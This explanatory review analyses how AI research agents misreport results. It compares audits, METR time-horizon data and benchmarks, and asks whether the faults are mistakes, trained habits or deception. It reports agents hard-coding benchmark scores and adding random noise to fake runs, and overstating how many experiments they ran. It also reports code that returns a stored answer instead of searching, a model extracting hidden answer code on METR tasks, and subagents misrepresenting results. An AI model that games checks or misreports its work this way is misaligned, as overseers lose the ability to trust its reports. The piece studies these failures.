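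Some cases are clearly worse than carelessness. In a paper about adapting image models to new conditions, Kimi Code wrote the benchmark scores into the program in advance, then generated the results of individual runs by adding random variation to them. The paper also reported two analyses for which the files contained no code or logs.

Claude Code was more likely to exaggerate a real experiment. One of its papers, about how compilers optimise programs, claimed to have tested 87 benchmarks, but the files supported only 20. A reader couldn't find the discrepancy from the paper alone. Even with the files, the three reviewing agents gave the paper an average score of 5.33, only slightly below the 5.60 it scored on the manuscript alone. Their instructions said to reject any paper whose numbers didn't match its results, so at least one of them either missed the problem or ignored the rule.

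Codex mostly avoided false claims by attempting less. It planned the fewest experiments and often described its papers as pilots or feasibility studies. One paper tested a single image model on a single small dataset. Such papers are weak, but the reader knows what the agent did. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time on them.

The share of papers that depart from the plan, 24% overall, comes closest to measuring unreported cuts. These departures include baselines missing from the code and ablations that the agent planned but never ran. But Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of these papers disclosed the departure, so the rate of unreported cuts could be lower than 24%. Their figure for papers with too few experiments is less useful here, because an agent can run a small experiment and describe it honestly. The guidelines also asked for "a fixed random seed",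 which some agents may have taken as permission to run only one seed.

Limited computing power probably wasn't the main constraint, at least for Codex. When the researchers redid its 24 papers on GPU-intensive topics with faster hardware, the average review score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26. They didn't run this test with Kimi Code, whose experiments fell furthest short of its plans.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

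Several studies now report something that sounds like a rate of false success claims, and most of the figures fall near one half.

| Study | What counts | Rate | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | At least one claim that no run supports | 60.5% of 800 runs | Claude Opus 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Results or methods that don't match the files | 38% of 117 papers | The researchers |
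| Lee and colleagues | A false claim of completed work | 50% of 135 papers | GPT-6 Astra |
| Yu and colleagues | Halting early and claiming full validation | 53% of 30 runs | A program that searched for phrases |

The agreement is mostly a coincidence. A single figure that the agent estimated instead of measuring can be enough to count in the top row, while the bottom row requires missing experiments. The studies also used different agents and tasks, which ranged from reproducing classic papers to tackling unsolved problems. Pooling all the runs would mostly reproduce the figure from the largest study, and having more runs doesn't make that study representative of the others.

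The 38% average in the second row combines rates of 5%, 31% and 77%, so it depends on which three agents the researchers tested. Results for the same model can also differ widely between methods. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in their two runs with Opus 4.8, yet overclaiming was among the ten most common faults for that model in the 800-run audit. Neither Fei and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues audited human papers and their files in the same way, so we can't say how much worse the agents are than people.

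Comparisons between agents within a study are more reliable, because the agents had the same tasks and auditor. But the two studies seem to disagree about how much agents differ. Fei and colleagues report that unsupported claims occurred at nearly the same rate in all eight systems, and conclude that the models cause them rather than the scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues found a fifteenfold difference between Codex and Kimi Code.

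The quotas may explain much of this. A judge that has to find three writing faults in every report will tend to find similar numbers in all of them, even if the faults are much more serious in some reports than in others. The researchers who inspected the 117 papers had no such quota. They also looked mainly for contradictions that anyone could verify, so their count is more like the count of invented results, which differed widely among the eight systems. Neither study can separate the effects of the model from those of the scaffold, because neither ran any model in more than one scaffold.

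## How do errors and shortcuts add up over a long run?

Audits of finished runs count faults, but they don't show how one fault leads to others. A research agent builds on its own earlier work, so early mistakes can do more damage than late ones. An error in loading the data, for example, can spoil every experiment that follows. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how quickly small errors can ruin a long run and how much it matters whether the agent repairs them.

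### A simple model

Suppose an agent makes a serious error at any given step with probability e, and catches and repairs a share c of these errors. An unrepaired error then enters the run at each step with probability e(1 − c), so a step goes well with probability 1 − e(1 − c). If the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps go well is

P(sound run) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

The runs that Fei and colleagues audited averaged 92 steps, so the table uses that length. Its error rate of 2% per step and its repair rates are invented for illustration.

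| Share of errors repaired (c) | Chance that a 92-step run is sound | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 34 |
| 50% | 40% | 69 |
| 90% | 83% | 346 |

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right will therefore usually produce a flawed run if it never repairs its errors. Repairing half of them has the same effect as making half as many. If the agent repaired 90% of its errors, it would still have only a 17% chance of a sound run over 877 steps, the number of model calls in the *AutoSFT* run.

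An error counts towards c only if the agent both notices and fixes it, and agents in the 800-run audit often noticed a serious flaw and left it in place. The model is also crude because it treats every surviving error as fatal, all steps as equally risky, and each error as unrelated to earlier ones.

### How a hidden cut affects later steps

Agents often catch an error because a later result looks wrong. That works only if the agent knows what the earlier steps really did.

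Suppose the agent in the image classifier example trains the baseline for 5 epochs to save time but leaves 20 in its notes. It later trains the new method for the full 20 epochs and sees a large improvement. The agent has no record of the cut, which would be an obvious explanation for the gain, so the new method appears to work. The agent might then spend the rest of its budget on ablations to explain an improvement that came from longer training.

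The logs may still record what happened, but later steps often use the agent's compressed memory or, as in Trehan and Chopra's pipeline, report files. An unreported cut can therefore lower c for every later step that relies on the report.

The formula can show how much this might matter. Suppose an agent repairs 90% of its errors for the first 20 steps, then makes a cut it doesn't record and repairs only 50% in the remaining 72. Even if the cut itself was harmless, the chance that no other error survives is 47%, compared with 83% if the agent had kept repairing 90%. These numbers are also invented, and the size of the real effect is unknown. A recorded cut may weaken the experiment just as much, but the agent can allow for it in later steps.

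### Half-lives and time horizons

In the simple model, each additional stretch of work reduces the chance of success by the same proportion. The best-known test of this idea uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time. Both horizons measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

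Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. With a half-life h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), which fixes the ratio between the two horizons:

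80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

By the same reasoning, the 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Ord considered the early data a reasonable match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of about 0.17 to 0.25. The gap looked much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

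That figure was unstable. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which raised the 50% horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and that of Opus 4.5 by 11%. In March, it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The table shows the values in METR's data file in October 2026, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, next to the 80% horizon that a constant failure rate would predict.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Actual ratio |
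|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 95 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 114 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 232 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 124 min | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 110 min | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 min | 336 min | 0.18 |

The individual estimates are noisy. For example, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. All six ratios are below 0.32, but the models attempted the same tasks, so the ratios aren't independent. Still, agents seem to fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from their 50% horizons.

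### Do agents become more reliable as they go?

One explanation is that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to change:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. A κ of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, which is close to several ratios in the table.

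Hamilton took the low value for humans as a sign that people correct their errors better, so someone who gets through the first few minutes rarely fails later. The result persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But the Weibull curve fits the data no better than METR's own curve, and the two give very different predictions for tasks on which agents almost always succeed.

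The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Ord had suggested in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of the tasks and 1 hour on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but it appears to fall because most of the long tasks that the agent completes are easy ones.

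Difficulty clearly varies, even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would succeed all six times on fewer than 2% of tasks.

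Statisticians disagree about how much this variation affects the 80% horizon. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than a minute for tasks picked at random. METR's figure was 15 minutes. In reply, a statistician who works with METR reported that a similar statistical model had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The estimates probably disagree because nobody completed some of the tasks, so the human times for those tasks are guesses. A bad guess makes a task look unusually easy or hard for its length.

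Human time may also be a poor measure of the number of risky steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily with each doubling. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

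Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that whenever the ratio between the horizons is below 0.25, as in every row of the table, the same METR curve could come from agents whose failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task. The apparent fall in failure rate could be entirely due to differences between tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task, for example, as in a single run of a two-hour task. If it succeeds in both shorter runs more often than that, the failure rate rises during the task.

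Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. In the older data, the rate appeared to rise for the five strongest models. In the newer data, the main analysis found a rise for nine of the ten strongest models, but an analysis limited to tasks with times from real human attempts found a rise for none of them. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Even a real rise might mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

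### Longer versions of the same task

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment, with 10,664 runs on generated tasks of varying length. It compared three shapes for the decline in success. Geometric decay, which the simple model predicts, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success fell off at a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failing. A slightly rising or falling failure rate could still look geometric when only three shapes are compared, so a constant failure rate is a reasonable approximation for these tasks but not an established fact.

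The simple model also assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. The models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the transcript. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

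This doesn't change the chance of an error-free run, because the agent in such a run has no earlier mistakes to react to. But it makes repairs less valuable than the formula implies, because a fixed mistake may remain in the agent's transcript and lead to others. An agent that leaves one error unfixed is also likely to make more. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and their tasks were much simpler than research.

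When METR read samples of failed runs for its 2025 paper, it found that models had become markedly better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. They still struggled with tasks that gave no clear feedback, which are common in research.

### Fifteen attempts to beat a baseline

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested how well agents sustain a whole research project. It gave the agent the data, baseline methods and scoring program from each of five award-level machine learning papers from 2025, but removed the paper's own method. The agent had to invent a method that beat the strongest baseline. Each project had one main sub-task and several others, which usually applied the same method to different data. There were 39 sub-tasks in total.

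In the main experiment, GPT-5 attempted each project three times with 12 hours and $10 of model credit. It could run the scoring program at any time. The table shows one of the main measures for each project, and higher is better. Runs without a valid result count as zero.

| Project | Baseline | Best of three runs | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image classes without forgetting old ones (accuracy, %) | 86.8 | 80.4 | 30.8 |
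| Extracting information from materials science texts (F1 score, %) | 83.5 | 42.3 | 14.1 |
| Matching images to captions (recall, %) | 60.7 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Explaining predictions from time series (CPD score) | 0.448 | 0.589 | 0.329 |
| Learning control tasks from stored experience (average return) | 3,395 | 1,407 | 580 |

Only one of the 15 runs beat the baseline on its main sub-task. That run, on explaining time series, also beat the original paper's score of 0.463. But it scored 31% above the baseline on one version of the measure and 8% below on the other, and the published improvement of 11.5% is the average of the two. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the success rate extends from below 1% to about 32%.

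The agent produced a valid result on the main sub-task in 12 of the 15 runs, but it completed only 26.5% of all sub-tasks on average and rarely finished the whole project.

Performance levelled off after about nine hours, and the agent then spent most of its effort on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments. Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run of each project with another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. They think the agent gradually lost track of what it had done as its transcript grew. That would fit a falling repair rate, but performance could also plateau because the easy improvements come first. The best runs also had the least room to improve, so extra time might have helped a run that had gone badly more.

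In another test, the researchers told agents the core idea of the removed method, but that wasn't enough either. The agent working on the control tasks understood the idea, which was to train a generator to produce extra practice data, but its generator never produced any. The log showed an empty data store at every checkpoint, yet the agent kept building on the generator and wrote that returns "should improve substantially". Nearly 2,000 messages later, it described its pipeline as being in a "strong state", when its average return was about 17, compared with the baseline's 3,395.

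Agents also misread the state of their jobs. The researchers gave some agents a tool for running experiments in parallel, to see whether it would help. One agent started three training jobs, saw that their logs were empty and assumed they had failed. It cancelled all three after 52 minutes, and its final score was zero.

An agent running Claude Code made the opposite mistake. Its training job crashed, and the log stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and noted that the timestamp was stuck, but it decided the computer was probably delaying the output and kept waiting until after 10 p.m. Each agent had settled on an explanation for the lack of new log output and didn't test it, so checking more often would not have helped either one.

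These failures suggest that c was low in many of the runs, though Garikaparthi and colleagues didn't measure it. Newer agents may do better. The researchers also tried GPT-5.2 in Codex and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which completed 63% and 43% of the sub-tasks when given 24 hours and a $20 budget. Both still had similar weaknesses, but all of these models are now about a year old.

### What happens when a false success counts

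One of the Claude Code runs also reported a success it hadn't achieved. In the project on matching images to captions, the agent trained one version of its model that found the right caption 79.0% of the time but the right image only 0.1% of the time. For another version, the figures were 0.1% and 79.26%. The agent presented the two high scores as the results of one method. The researchers discovered this and discarded the result, but a benchmark without such a check would have recorded strong performance in both directions.

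False successes can greatly distort a measurement, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often cheated, either by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a method that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. Such reward hacking differs from an unreported cut to an experiment, but both make a run look more successful than it was.

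| How METR scores the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The scoring rule changes the result by a factor of at least 24. For comparison, METR (2026) noted in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, though wider for the newest models. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

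Long horizons are especially sensitive to false successes because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, the success rate drops from 80% at 70 minutes to 50% at 12 hours. If false successes shifted that curve to put 12-hour tasks at 60%, the 50% horizon would roughly double. If they shifted it to put those tasks at 80%, the horizon would grow tenfold. METR also has few long tasks to average over, since only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

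On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's summary of a May 2026 METR report. METR flags suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people then review them. A research agent that accepts its own results without such review can base its next experiment on a false success.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A high score on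 tasks that a program can check is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can judge its own research.

### Successes that needed a person

In everyday use, a person often repairs what the agent misses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that success rates for coding agents used by the company's researchers had generally risen since January. But someone had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures cover the previous six months, use an AI classifier to judge outcomes, and exclude tasks where the outcome was uncertain.

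An intervention might correct an error, supply missing information or change the goal, so the figure isn't an error rate. But the interventions mean that OpenAI's success rates partly reflect the people supervising the agents, whereas METR's agents work alone. The situation at Anthropic appears to be similar. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed research there from August to October 2026, and that staff told METR the work advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

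Progress on real research tasks may also be slower than benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared newer data from OpenAI with METR's time horizons. Between June and October, the length of internal research tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so the two sets of numbers may differ even if both are right.

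The simple model suggests why occasional help is so valuable. The agent that repairs half of its errors has a 40% chance of a sound 92-step run. If a supervisor catches and repairs half of the errors that the agent misses, the chance rises to 63%. But the supervisor has to be able to see those errors, and an unreported cut will mislead someone who reads only the agent's report as easily as it misleads the agent in later steps.

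## Are these behaviours mistakes, trained habits or deception?

A false claim in an agent's report can have several causes. The agent may believe the claim. It may have learned in training to write confident reports whatever the results. Or it may know that the claim is false and want the reader to believe it, which is what deception means here. In the earlier example, the agent that copied "20 epochs" from its plan wrote something false, but this was not deception in that sense.

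The published evidence mostly fits mistakes and trained habits. Some agents knowingly took shortcuts, but the studies of research agents described here don't show an agent planning to mislead its readers. The studies weren't designed to rule that out. The table lists six explanations, several of which could be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The agent misjudges how much it can do in an hour | It rushes or stops early even when it can see the clock |
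| It loses its instructions as its working memory fills | It follows rules at first and breaks them later, and restating them helps |
| Training rewarded work that looks finished | Reports are polished and confident whatever the results |
| Training never rewarded good use of a budget | Some agents leave most of a budget unspent and others run out |
| Its self-review has no power over the report | The review names a flaw and the conclusion stays the same |
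| It intends to mislead | Its private reasoning admits what the report hides, and it hides more when it expects no check |

### Time, budgets and forgotten rules

Agents that stop early usually have the information they need about time. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents checked their budgets frequently, according to the logs. An agent with a poor sense of time could know how many hours it had left and still misjudge what it could do in them. This would explain why one agent killed a ten-hour training run with 21 hours left.

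But agents can estimate time well when they measure it. Fei and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to train a model on medical data. Its first speed test gave 14.67 seconds per step. The agent recognised this as start-up delay, measured again and got 0.10 seconds. It then tested the full program on real data, got 0.22 seconds and lowered its estimate of how much training it could do.

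The same run still produced nothing, because the agent started training in the background and ended its turn, relying on a message that the scaffold would wake it later. The scaffold shut everything down before the training finished. This was a mistake about the environment, and the agent had no reason to want that outcome.

A poor sense of time also can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 with nearly 100 hours left, while the Opus 4.8 agent on the same question spent only 40% of its money. A lack of practice with budgets would explain both. If an agent's training tasks rarely penalised it for wasting money or leaving hours unused, it would have had little chance to learn to plan. This is a guess, because neither study examined how the models were trained.

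The evidence for forgotten instructions is more direct. Kirgis and colleagues set their two agents strict limits on paper and abstract length, and both final papers exceeded them. Each agent also had one prepaid review from a commercial tool, but only one agent used it. As described earlier, the agents acknowledged the rules on exploration at first and ignored them later.

Forgetting the instructions probably doesn't explain the weak experiments. In the rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol, the scaffold put nearly all the instructions in a file that the agent read on every turn, but the resulting paper had much the same weaknesses. The rerun also used a different model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the instructions, but repeating them was clearly not enough to prevent the weaknesses.

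### What training may have rewarded

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by scoring its answers and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the finished report, a confident report with a hidden flaw can score higher than an honest report of a failure.

Fei and colleagues' automated grader, which compared some of the agents' conclusions with those of the original papers, shows how this could happen. One agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to explain why four related compounds break down at different temperatures. It fitted its model to the four known temperatures and then reported that the model reproduced them. The grader gave the agent 0.9 out of 1 for matching the paper's conclusion.

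An agent using MiniMax-M3 was more open and scored much worse. It trained a vision system for a robot gripper on images of 64 × 64 pixels for 12 epochs, while the original study used 4056 × 3040 pixels and 139 epochs. The agent disclosed both cuts, reported that the gripper never succeeded, and received an overall score of 0.11. The low score was partly deserved, because the agent also concluded that the hypothesis was false, which such a small experiment couldn't show. But the grader was checking the conclusion, so disclosing the cuts did little for the agent's score.

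These scores come from an evaluation, and nothing indicates that a developer trained a model on them. They show only that it is easy to accidentally reward work that looks finished.

Some premature stops look like habits from ordinary chat, where checking in with the user is good behaviour. One agent using Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and added "Ready for your next instruction." Another started its forecasting models in the background and asked, "What would you like me to focus on next?" Nobody was there to answer, and the scaffold killed the job. Neither agent claimed to have finished the research.

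If training causes such habits, models from different developers should differ even in the same scaffold. Fei and colleagues recorded premature termination, which they define as giving up at the first sign of difficulty, in 16% of all runs. Among the six models that ran in Claude Code, the rate ranged from 6% for Sonnet 5 to 23% for Qwen3.7-Max. GPT-5 mini, which ran in Codex, had a rate of 44%. These differences are consistent with trained habits, but they could also arise because weaker models run into more difficulties.

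### A review that cannot stop the report

In the 800-run audit, agents usually found a serious flaw in their own work and then left it in place. Fei and colleagues point out that each agent reviews its own report, and that the scaffold accepts the report even if the agent changes nothing after the review.

The instructions may have made this worse. They told agents to save a preliminary result as soon as they had one, write the paper, and then add a "Peer Review" section naming its weakest point and the evidence that would change the verdict. They didn't tell agents to fix that weakness or revise the abstract, although a note beside the conclusion field said to "hedge honestly" if the evidence was weak. An agent could follow the review instructions closely and still be labelled as leaving a flaw uncorrected.

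This pattern is hard to explain as deception, because an agent that wanted to hide a broken baseline would be unlikely to describe it in the same paper. The misleading abstract is still a problem, but the agent seems to have written it without connecting it to the description of the baseline.

Agents do revise their claims when given a reason to, as they did after reviews in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues think the main weaknesses survived partly because the reviews listed them among many minor problems, and the agents gave every problem similar weight.

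One outside reviewing tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance for early drafts. Reviews from the other tools and the agents' own reviewers were much more critical, and one criticism was that the results "hinge on n=1 cells", meaning single observations. Both agents also relied too heavily on the favourable review and cited it in their final reports. A person might do the same out of wishful thinking, without intending to deceive anyone.

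### Two verdicts on Opus 4.8

The biggest disagreement in the evidence is about how honest Claude Opus 4.8 is. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed, and found no significant reward hacking. Fei and colleagues found that the model exaggerated its findings and concealed negative results in 86 of its 100 runs, and that this was its most common fault.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Fei and colleagues |
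|---|---|---|
| Main runs with Opus 4.8 | 2 | 100 |
| Scaffold | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
| Question | An unpublished machine learning problem | A problem from one of seven sciences |
| Time limit | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Review | A separate subagent, over many rounds | The agent itself, once, at the end |
| Who looked for faults | The researchers | Claude Opus 5, told to find 25 to 40 problems per run |

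Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments that made a conclusion more compelling. They say reward hacking in their study would mean using a paper to deceive the reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. The reviewer subagent never recommended acceptance, so it seems neither paper could have met that condition.

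The definition also excludes unattractive unsupported conclusions, such as the TabPFN agent's claim that the alarm it was looking for could not exist. Some of the study's collaborators thought settling on a negative result so early resembled reward hacking. Under the definitions used here, it is an unsupported claim, although the agent hid nothing.

Fei and colleagues' label is much broader. It combines exaggeration with concealment, so the figure of 86 doesn't show how many reports concealed anything. A related label covers agents that leave out critical limitations "deliberately or carelessly". Neither label measures dishonesty, because either can apply to an agent that made an accidental error.

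Two shadow evaluations are also a small sample. In 49 of the 100 Opus 4.8 runs, the audit found claims that no run supported. If each shadow evaluation had the same 49% risk, the chance that both would be free of such claims would be 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%, so two clean runs would be unsurprising. If the risk were 86%, the chance would be only 2%, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the gap in overclaiming.

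The two studies' findings are more consistent on outright invention. The audit found invented results in only 3 of the Opus 4.8 runs and invented citations or experimental steps in 14, the lowest figure among the eight models.

The shadow evaluations also contain examples of honest behaviour. The Personas agent had planned to report that traits would transfer to behaviours it hadn't trained, but dropped this claim when an early test found no effect. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The TabPFN agent saw a replication that seemed to reverse its negative finding, checked the statistics and found an error. This is weaker evidence of honesty because the correction protected the agent's existing conclusion.

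GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly in the rerun. It registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. These results surprised some of the collaborators. Before seeing them, 7 of 11 had predicted that the agent would cherry-pick results, and 4 had predicted that it would misreport or lie about an experiment's success.

### Five false reports that never reached the paper

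In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent hallucinated or misrepresented its results to the orchestrator, the agent coordinating the run. The orchestrator had been explicitly told to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five.

The finding of no significant reward hacking therefore describes the whole system, including its checks. If the orchestrator had accepted those results, they could have ended up in the papers. The researchers don't say how many of the five were hallucinations and how many misrepresentations, and the word "misrepresent" doesn't establish intent.

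The agents in the 800-run audit also had instructions to be honest, which included never fabricating a plausible-looking number, considering an alternative explanation and describing anything they hadn't tested. The two studies therefore differed more in how the work was checked than in whether the agents were told to be honest. In one, separate agents examined the work with days left to revise it, while in the other, the agent that wrote the paper reviewed it at the end of a short run.

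The people and programs judging the work had biases too. The Opus 5 judge's quotas probably raised its counts, although its instructions also required it to read each problem charitably and credit real strengths. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than those they didn't. Running the same judge without a quota on both sets of logs would show how much of the disagreement remains.

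### Shortcuts in plain sight

Cases in which an agent knew it was taking a shortcut come closest to deception. In one run that Fei and colleagues audited, the agent had to write a program that searched for the best way to protect a quantum computer from errors. By default, its program skipped the search and returned a stored answer. The real search ran only if someone changed a setting, which never happened during grading.

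This is reward hacking, because the program scored without doing the task. The agent didn't hide it from anyone who read the code, though, since the comments explained exactly what the default setting did. The stored answer had probably come from a real search in an earlier session.

Another agent, using MiniMax-M3, compared a small forecasting model with an LSTM. It gave recent values of the quantity being forecast to the small model but not to the LSTM. According to a comment in the code, these inputs "go to the shallow model only". The small model had an average error of 5.95%, against 48.79% for the LSTM, and the agent concluded that deep sequence models weren't necessary.

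The agent's own analysis then showed that the value from one hour earlier was the most useful input, so the agent had enough information to see that the comparison was unfair. It might have assumed at first that an LSTM didn't need these inputs because LSTMs read sequences anyway, but that wouldn't justify keeping the conclusion after the analysis.

Some cases fall between a mistake and deception. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on its simulated data. It called the idea that this data was harder than real data "plausible", then dismissed it with weak arguments, although an earlier version of the simulation, with stronger signals, had produced 100% accuracy. Fei and colleagues classify this as confirmation bias. The agent seems to have been defending a conclusion, but we can't tell whether it believed its arguments.

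An agent's openness in its code is only moderate evidence of good faith, because an agent that expects nobody to read its code has no reason to hide anything there. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, show that a current model will use prohibited methods to complete a task. By contrast, in the open-ended runs of the 800-run audit, the agents never saw the judge's grading rules, and the researchers found no deliberate attempts to exploit the judge.

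### Is it the model or the scaffold?

If the causes lie in the model, changing the scaffold should make little difference. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. The tasks included simulating molecules, identifying unknown substances and working out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. The runs combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds.

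The researchers estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from separate test questions, then built a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the type and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

These percentages measure success at the task, not honesty. They also depend on what the researchers compared. The three models differed greatly in ability, but the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and commands in one stream of text, while in the other scaffold it sends commands as structured requests. Neither scaffold had a separate reviewer that could block a report, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about whether such a reviewer would help.

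Even this small change can matter on other tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on 15 simulated retail tasks differed by 0.267, or four tasks, between the same two types of scaffold. Each task was attempted only once, so some of that difference could be chance.

*ReCreate* (2026) compared five coding scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, and the five solved 184 different problems between them. Luck may also explain some of the additional 37, since five attempts with the same scaffold would probably solve more problems than one.

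The more relevant evidence from Ríos-García and colleagues is about how the agents reasoned. In 68% of the runs they analysed, the agent collected a piece of evidence and then didn't use it. Agents revised a belief after evidence against it in only 26% of runs. One agent working out the structure of a molecule noticed that its proposed structure predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three, but submitted it anyway.

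This closely resembles the behaviour of the research agents that found a flaw but kept their conclusion. Here, though, the agent was scored on whether its answer was right, so ignoring the evidence could only lower its score. That makes poor reasoning a better explanation than deception, at least for this kind of failure.

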